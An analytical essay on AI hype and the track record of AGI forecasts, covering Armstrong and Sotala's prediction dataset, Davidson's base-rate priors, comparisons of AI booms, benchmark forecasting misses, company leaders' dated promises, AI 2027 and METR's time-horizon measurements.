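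The AAAI panel, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, blames the scale of current hype partly on the mainstream press and social media, and on the word "AI" itself. It borrows a comparison from Narayanan and Kapoor, in which people have only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, trucks and rockets, and would easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about all. Similarly, a success in protein folding may make a firm's invoice software seem more capable than it is.

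In the panel's survey, 79% disagreed that the public perception of AI matches reality, and 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research. But respondents chose their topics, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to choose this one. The question about public perception also didn't distinguish between overestimating and underestimating AI. The panel assumes that nearly everyone meant the public overestimates AI, which is plausible, but someone who thought the public underestimated it would have given the same answer.

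Sceptics have incentives too, since they sell books and lectures or run companies with rival methods. But incentives don't explain every error. Hinton had little to gain from his prediction about radiologists, and the developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI without a financial incentive to do so.

### Forgotten successes, delays and failures

Defenders of AI research object that lists of disappointments are unfair because people stop counting a success as AI once they are used to it, a tendency called the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often quoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Few people who dictate messages to their phones or translate foreign menus with the camera think of these as achievements of AI, although researchers worked towards both for decades.

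The objection is right that nobody can calculate how often promises fail from a list of failures alone. That would require a list of all promises, written down when people made them. In the AAAI survey, 59% of respondents supported creating such a list for AI and checking it regularly.

But it can be reasonable to change one's mind about what a success means. Before 1997, many people thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, which gave people a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. It is less reasonable to name a test in advance, watch a machine pass it, and then demand another without explaining what was wrong with the first.

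Some promises made since 2012 were fulfilled late and others failed, as with the earlier promises since 1956 that did not come true on time. Waymo's driverless taxis arrived late, but Ford and Uber gave up their own programmes. Hinton's forecast about reading scans may also come true late, but his advice to stop training radiologists was a mistake in 2016 and would have made today's shortage worse. It is too early to tell whether the small effect on company profits is a delay or a failure.

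The claim that a failure is only a delay needs support, because anyone can make it as long as nobody has given up. One test is whether a relevant measure is moving towards the original target, and how fast. Waymo's rides are good evidence, since they rose from none to more than 1.5 million a month in California alone. Growth in lines of code is much weaker evidence, because producing more code was not the target.

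## Whether past disappointments count against forecasts of near-term AGI

Many people who hear that AGI may be a few years away answer that they have heard this before. Their argument is roughly:

1. AI experts have often said that AGI was near.
2. They were wrong.
3. Today's experts resemble them.
4. So we should discount what today's experts say.

Even if past disappointments are a reason to distrust forecasts of near-term AGI, they don't show that AGI must be far off, although some people conclude that they do. Similarly, if an unreliable witness says it is raining, we have little reason to believe it, but we haven't learned that it is dry.

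### The record of past forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the first two premises on 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for the institute now called MIRI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala found that about a third of the predicted dates for AI were 16 to 25 years after the forecast. The share was 21 of 62 for predictions they classed as expert and 13 of 33 for the rest. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts looked just like non-expert forecasts and past failures. They also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 dates fell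 within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts. People become good at a kind of judgment when they make it repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but nobody who forecasts AGI has had that feedback. They add that it is much easier to predict how long steady work will take than when someone will have a new idea. Many forecasters in the collection expected AI once computers were fast enough, without showing that new ideas weren't also needed.

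Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that they misread a column of their spreadsheet, and that they agree. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert intuition, not whether the forecaster was an expert. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, for example, had predictions in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, and Grace published the result.

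| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers may be more optimistic because they know more, or because optimists choose to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists the second effect as a likely bias, along with the greater chance that optimistic predictions are published. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which kept 65 forecasts after removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries, people who volunteered a forecast in public named dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. This gap gives a rough idea of the size of such biases. A decade matters much more to a forecast of AGI by 2030 than to a forecast of AGI this century.

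The collection is also too narrow to represent expert opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three groups: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts from people who discuss the future on the same mailing lists are not independent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, so the collection contains about one in twenty of them.

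Most of these forecasts have not failed yet. In the shortened collection, the median date by which forecasters thought human-level AI more likely than not was 2037. The second premise is therefore true of Simon's and Minsky's early forecasts, but nobody can yet say whether it is true of most of the others. The six forecasts from before 1980 were all more optimistic than the median. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, respondents to a larger survey from that period did not share their optimism.

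### How much a false alarm matters

Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. An expert then says that it will. Assume that experts say this with a probability of 0.9 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. Then

chance after hearing the claim = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If the probability of a false alarm were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same claim would have raised the chance of near-term AGI to 50%. Past false alarms therefore make the claim much weaker evidence, but it still doesn't lower the chance below the original 10%. It would do so only if experts were more likely to announce AGI when it is far away than when it is near, which is hard to believe. With the probability at 0.6, an expert's refusal to say that AGI was near would be stronger evidence than the claim, since it would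 lower the chance from 10% to about 3%.

The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, and the right number depends on who makes the claim. In almost any year since 1956, somebody in the field has thought AGI was near, so the existence of such a person is almost no evidence that it is. An early date is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who used to expect AGI in the distant future.

The discount also applies only to the expert's word. If an expert points to a system that has solved an open problem in mathematics, other people can check the solution themselves, so Minsky's expectations in 1967 have no bearing on whether they should believe it.

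### Seventy years without AGI

The failure to build AGI so far is a better reason for doubt than the false alarms. Laplace's rule of succession, which can estimate the bias of a coin from past tosses, also gives a simple base rate here. Treat each year from 1957 to 2026 as an attempt that failed. After 70 failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(70 + 2), or about 1.4%. For the next ten years it is

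1 − (71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 71/81 ≈ 12%

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that this calculation starts with far too high an estimate. Someone who had used the rule at the Dartmouth workshop would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, but ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. Because the rule starts so high, its estimate is still too high after 70 failures.

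Davidson therefore replaces the initial 50% with a lower probability, 1/*N*. In the version he mostly uses,

chance of success in the next year = 1/(*N* + *n*)

where *n* is the number of years that have failed so far. Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. Davidson prefers *N* = 300, which means that AGI has an even chance of arriving within the first 299 years. After 70 failures, this gives 0.27% for the next year and 2.6% for the next ten.

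With *N* = 300, the failures lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Someone who expects a project to take centuries isn't surprised that it is unfinished after 70 years. So the record alone can't justify a very low probability of AGI, and anyone who assigns one must have thought AGI extremely hard from the start.

The date when the attempts began is also debatable. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power suggests that computers before 2000 were too weak for AGI. If so, earlier attempts were certain to fail and are not evidence about later ones, so only 26 failures count. By Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the next ten years then rises from 12% to 27%, but with *N* = 300 it only rises from 2.6% to 3.0%.

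### Counting effort instead of years

Counting by calendar year treats 1960, when a few dozen people worked on AI, like 2026. Davidson also tried two other ways to count. In one, each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done is a new attempt. In the other, each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system is one. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, were:

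| What counts as an attempt | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| 1% more research in total | 8% |
| 1% more computing power for the largest system | 15% |

Basing the estimate on the amount of research doubles it, because AI research has grown unusually fast. The number of AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, while American research as a whole grew by about 4% a year.

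Trials can be counted in doublings of computing power. By Davidson's figures, computing became about 100 billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, and spending on the largest system rose from an assumed $1 to $4.6 million. Together these make about 59 doublings, none of which produced AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of *m*/(60 + *m*) that AGI arrives within the next *m* doublings.

Davidson expected computing to become another 100 times cheaper by 2036. If spending on the largest system reached $100 million, there would be 11 more doublings and a 15% chance of AGI. If it reached $100 billion, there would be 21 doublings and a 26% chance. With his own, more careful starting probabilities, the chances are 11% and 20%, and the 15% in the table is roughly their average. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending had passed the lower assumption 13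 years before 2036.

Davidson averaged over all three counts, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18%.

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's method, called the method "useless" because AI research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials are only a way to spread probability over the amount of effort AGI might take. They do that reasonably well, but they can't justify the starting probability, which is why his range is so wide.

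If AGI needs several breakthroughs, early success was never likely, so early failure is weaker evidence against later success. Davidson modelled AGI as two independent achievements, assuming only that at least one was still missing, and kept the chance of success within the first hundred years the same. Counted by calendar year, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4%. Sceptics may object that needing several breakthroughs should make AGI less likely. If three independent breakthroughs are missing and each has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the chance that all three arrive is only 12.5%. But this calculation requires knowing that three are still missing and that progress on one doesn't help with the others.

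All these estimates leave out what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they have been isolated since 1956 and know only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. In 2021 he thought this omission made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. Someone making a forecast in 2026 should start from such an estimate, then account for the fact that a single system can write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, but can't yet learn on the job as people do.

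### Which past cases are comparable?

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar. Sceptics usually choose earlier forecasts of AGI, and every one whose date has passed has been wrong. This record is weaker evidence against near-term AGI than it looks, because forecasts of any invention's arrival keep failing until it succeeds, as those of powered flight did before 1903.

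Optimists prefer to compare AGI with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. Davidson lists 11 such achievements, all of them successes, which took a median of 75 years. Adding 75 years to 1956 would put AGI in 2031. But if the same fields had also pursued 11 goals that they never reached, only about a quarter of the 22 projects would have succeeded within 75 years. Davidson recognises the bias from leaving out failures and also gives a more cautious estimate.

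The table shows what his reference classes imply for 2027 to 2036 if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. The last column applies his formula to 70 years without success.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 4.8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |
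| Ambitious technologies, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious technologies, lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.3% |

Davidson considers all these comparisons fairly weak. The data are best for the conjectures, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

The conjectures show how a base rate can mislead someone who has better information. The rate of about 1 in 170 a year comes from a time when people had to find the proofs largely by themselves. AI's rapid improvement at mathematics is a reason to expect a higher rate from now on, though how much higher can't be estimated from the old figure.

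### Is this boom like the earlier ones?

The third premise, that today's experts resemble the earlier ones, is partly true. Like the earlier experts, they are optimistic, and many of them profit if others believe them. Whether they have better evidence matters more. The table compares the present boom with the two earlier ones, using figures from Muehlhauser and Senator for the 1980s and from Senator and OpenAI for today.

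| | Early AI, 1956–73 | Expert systems, 1980s | Language models, 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Almost none | Industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988 | A single developer earns billions |
| Users | Researchers | Large companies; DEC had 40 systems in use by 1988 | 78% of organisations use some AI; ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 |
| Measured progress | Demonstrations that researchers chose themselves | Savings on particular jobs | Many public tests, some of them flawed |
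| Breadth of one method | General in theory, puzzles in practice | New rules for every job | One model for many jobs |
| Main source of money | Governments | Companies, investors and governments | Profits of large technology firms, and investors |

Breadth is the most relevant difference for AGI. In the 1980s several firms sold "shells", expert systems without any knowledge in them, for customers to fill in. Senator explains that this was not a viable business because gathering the knowledge was the main cost. Success with computer orders therefore did little to help a customer who wanted to diagnose diseases. A language model comes with a great deal of knowledge about both subjects, although it may be wrong.

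Progress is also easier to check now. Nobody could have measured how close SHRDLU was to general intelligence, whereas ARC-AGI-3 at least tests systems on games that are new to most people who play them. But coding benchmarks have overstated how useful AI is, so rising scores are better evidence that systems are improving than of how far they are from general intelligence.

Revenue and user numbers show that people find the systems useful, which was never true of the General Problem Solver. But they are weak evidence that AGI is near, since a product can be popular without being intelligent. In the 1980s, nearly every big American company had an AI group or was looking into expert systems, yet few people expected human-level AI to result.

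The present AI boom is far bigger than the one in expert systems. Senator compares the roughly $1 billion invested in expert systems in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024. That is over eighty times as much after inflation, though the two estimates may not count the same things. More money pays for more attempts, but investors also need far more revenue to recover it. Senator cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

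Researchers have also concentrated on one method. Senator counted two papers that mentioned large language models in their titles at the AAAI's 2023 conference and 264 at its 2025 conference. If LeCun is right that these models are a dead end, finding a replacement may take longer because the field has neglected the alternatives.

### Why a bust would not prove a ceiling

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. The first is disillusionment, in which expectations collapse and funding dries up, as happened with expert systems. The second is realism, in which expectations slowly settle at a sensible level. The third is what he calls explosion, in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He counts the internet as an explosion, even though its boom ended in a crash. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology stocks lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and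 October 2002, while the percentage of American adults who used the internet kept growing.

Investors can lose money on a technology that is improving quickly if it earns less than they paid for it. Suppose a company borrows $50 billion for chips that last five years. It must earn $10 billion a year to repay the loan, plus enough to cover interest, wages and electricity. If competitors with equally good models drive prices down and it earns only $8 billion a year, it will go bankrupt even if its models keep improving.

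The AI slump of the 1980s came partly from changes in the computer market and partly from the limits of AI itself. The makers of specialized AI computers failed because ordinary workstations became cheaper. Customers also found that expert systems were brittle, which more money would not have fixed. The fall in funding alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

Continued investment does not show that a method has no ceiling. Japan's government funded the Fifth Generation project for a decade, but the project missed its main goals. Investors today may keep paying because they fear missing out, or because they would rather spend for another year than admit a loss.

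A bust could still delay AGI. If progress depends on computing power, less money means fewer and smaller attempts. When Davidson counted attempts by computing power, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about half as high with low spending as with high spending. Some researchers would also leave the field, as they did after the 1980s. But the chips and published methods would remain, and the surviving companies could buy the chips cheaply.

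Evidence of a ceiling on capability has to come from the systems themselves. If several developers kept increasing their spending for years and tried different methods, but saw no improvement on tasks their systems had not trained on, that would be strong evidence of a ceiling.

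## How recent forecasts of AI progress have fared

Most of the AGI forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala studied are for dates still to come, so nobody can score them yet. But since about 2016 people have made many predictions about particular tests, sales figures and jobs, and the dates for a good number of these predictions have passed.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that machines would need perhaps ten more years to beat the best players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his time, in March 2016.

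The MATH benchmark contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021, when the best model solved about 7% of them, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict later scores. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had expected.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. It asked them how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.3% chance and the median expert 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four benchmark questions, the superforecasters had given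 the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the miss.

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has made similar errors. The median expert forecast that the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, would be 14%. A model has already scored 33%, but on an earlier set of problems, which may have been easier or may have leaked into its training data. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, though probably for a different set of problems.

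Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by several groups with the past 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and experts somewhat less. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Within two years, Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann Hypothesis, though the researchers may not have had in mind a proof by a mathematician and a model together. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would achieve such a result by the end of 2027.

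Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had some reason to notice underestimates. Researchers have underestimated progress on some tasks and overestimated it on others. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent expected machines to write a good school history essay in about ten years and to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant in about six. Language models were writing such essays by 2023, but no robot could fold laundry that well by 2022.

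### Dated promises by company leaders

The heads of AI companies have mostly erred in the other direction.

| Who and when | Statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | By the end of 2025, models beat most people at mathematics but still failed at much ordinary office work |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | "Probably in 2025", Meta and others will have an AI that works as "a sort of midlevel engineer" | Coding agents spread quickly, but engineers still assigned and reviewed the work |
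| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | In 2025 agents may "materially change the output of companies" | The share of McKinsey's respondents who saw any effect on profit barely changed between 2025 and 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and may write essentially all of it in twelve | Anthropic put Claude's share of its own code at over 80% in May 2026; other firms were mostly further behind |

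Each of these four statements is hedged with a word like "may" or "probably", so each could have been reasonable even though it turned out to be wrong. Four misses out of four are harder to excuse. But these statements are remembered largely because they were bold, so they may not be representative of forecasts in general.

Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to eighteen. Amodei's forecast roughly fits this rule if the forecast covers only Anthropic, but not if it covers all programmers, which is how most listeners understood it. Some bold claims did better, including one in July 2025 by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who got it right.

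It is too early to judge most predictions of AGI itself. Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away. In May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and in October 2026 he suggested 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His predicted date moved several years earlier in ten months, unlike I. J. Good's, which moved later over time. Hassabis also acknowledged that he had used some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason not to read every such remark as a considered forecast.

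### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to score because it goes month by month and includes many numbers. In the scenario, a company has AI that programs better than any human by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year.

The forecasters themselves judged that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to closer to 75%. By August 2026 their estimate was 70% to 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In the scenario, superhuman programmers arrive 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace they would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, and at 75% after about 31 months, in November 2027.

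Some of the scenario's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but the best actual score was about 75%, as a commenter pointed out in a forum thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. It also predicted that its largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures.

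Todd adds that the scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, not their median forecast. The difference matters because AI could arrive many years late but only a little early. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a probability of 20%, each year from 2028 to 2031 15%, and all later years together 20%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. This forecaster should expect events to move more slowly than in the scenario, so a grade of 75% is better than it sounds.

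### METR's time horizon

Much of the argument about the next few years relies on one chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task usually takes a person with the right expertise, not how long the model works.

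The researchers timed people on software and reasoning tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. With *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 1, a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks but only 20% of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

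METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated growth of about tenfold a year since 2024, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks takes about three years at the old rate and 19 months at the new one. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer raise spending on reinforcement learning so quickly.

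Time-horizon estimates become unreliable when models can complete most of the tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original figure took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already described the expanded set as "nearly saturated" in February. To find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Suppose METR has only four tasks longer than 16 hours, each of which takes a person 24 hours, and relies on those alone. If a model completes two of them, the formula with *b* = 1 gives a horizon of 24 hours. If it completes one more, the horizon triples to 72 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had.

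In November METR published a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. So the predicted slowdown had not appeared. However, METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks instead of timing people doing them, so any error in those estimates would also affect the horizon.

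Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The same measure on real work

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary for general readers, METR cautioned from the start that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote assistant's, and that the link to practical effects was unclear. Even so, readers often take METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes.

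Companies have since released data on their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because the task length for OpenAI grew slowly between June and October 2026.

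Part of the gap comes from how human time is measured. METR's times are for skilled people new to the project, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. The remaining three- or fourfold gap may reflect the vague instructions and messy surroundings of real work.

Whether progress has been slow depends on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these estimates for research tasks that agents did on their own:

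| Human time for the task | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If METR's formula fits these figures, the 50% horizon rose from a little under an hour to a little over two hours in seven months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table, but the 16-minute figure matches Naam's. Agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing at some short ones. The rise in the 50% horizon helps employers who can check the results, but those who want to stop checking have to wait for the 80% horizon to rise.

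Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Present forecasts side by side

Forecasts of "AGI" range from 2027 to 2050, but they concern different events.

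| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | December 2024 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 (50% chance) | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
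| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes four specified tests | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, "first general AI" | July 2026 | A harder set of tests, one of them with a robot | October 2032 | None |
| AI Futures | August 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 (three medians) | Companies go as fast as they can |
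| AI Futures | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The institute's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it is earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Its experts' median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) contrasts the institute's detailed definition of AGI with the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction is just "AGI 2027". The report grades its predictions every year, so this one will need a definition.

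The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as the evidence does. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI, which combines the predictions of the website's users, moved later between 2025 and July 2026, even as benchmark scores rose steeply. The question's requirements offer a simpler explanation than growing scepticism among users, though that is also possible. A single system must pass a particular kind of Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The Turing test has to resemble one from a contest last held in 2019. Better scores on research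 mathematics don't help a model pass these tests, and the forecast date moves later with each month that passes without anyone running all four on one system.

AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its dates the most. Kokotajlo's median for the automated programmer went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in spring 2026, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and to November 2027 in August. One of their methods uses the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, called the uplift. They assume that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

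months until automation = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put the target about 21 months away (5 × log₂ 19), in May 2028. With his lower bound for the present uplift, 1.04, the date moves to spring 2030. So two years of the disagreement can come from the present uplift, which nobody has measured well.

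In November the group went further and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Their main new evidence was a METR report estimating that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's contribution alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The group calculates that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

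This is a large change to base on one report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's caveats that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter because so much of the report is redacted.

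Others have changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Even most people who worry about AI takeover expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine describes these people as a small circle, and several were reacting to the same report, so their forecasts are far from independent.

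### Tests, practical effects and selection

These examples suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate its practical effects. The first claim is well supported for forecasts made since 2021, but the second has weaker support.

On the practical measures in Todd's comparison, forecasting panels were either right or too cautious. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The bold claims came mostly from company leaders, who talk about jobs and AGI more than about benchmark scores. Forecasts may therefore seem bolder about the wider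 world than about tests partly because different people made them.

The choice of examples could also create the pattern. Suppose forecasters give each of 20 benchmarks a 50% chance of being solved by 2026, and ten are solved. Their forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but a writer who lists only the ten solved benchmarks will conclude that the forecasters underestimated AI every time. The bias is reversed for promises, because people rarely notice when a cautious statement like "most people will still have their jobs in 2026" comes true.

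When current test scores are low, a forecast can also be too low by much more than it can be too high. If the best model scores 5% and someone forecasts 14%, the forecast can hardly be more than nine points too high, but it can be 86 points too low. The most memorable errors will therefore be underestimates even if forecasters err equally often in both directions. As Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no benchmark has a scale on which one more point always means the same gain in ability, so a 30-point error may correspond to a small or a large misjudgement of AI.

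The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its questions before anyone knew the answers, so selection after the fact can't explain its panels' results. But the questions were not independent. Todd attributes many of his misses to a single mistake. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who made that mistake would underestimate scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks all at once. Ten such misses are strong evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that forecasters will underestimate it next time, since many have now adopted the faster trend.
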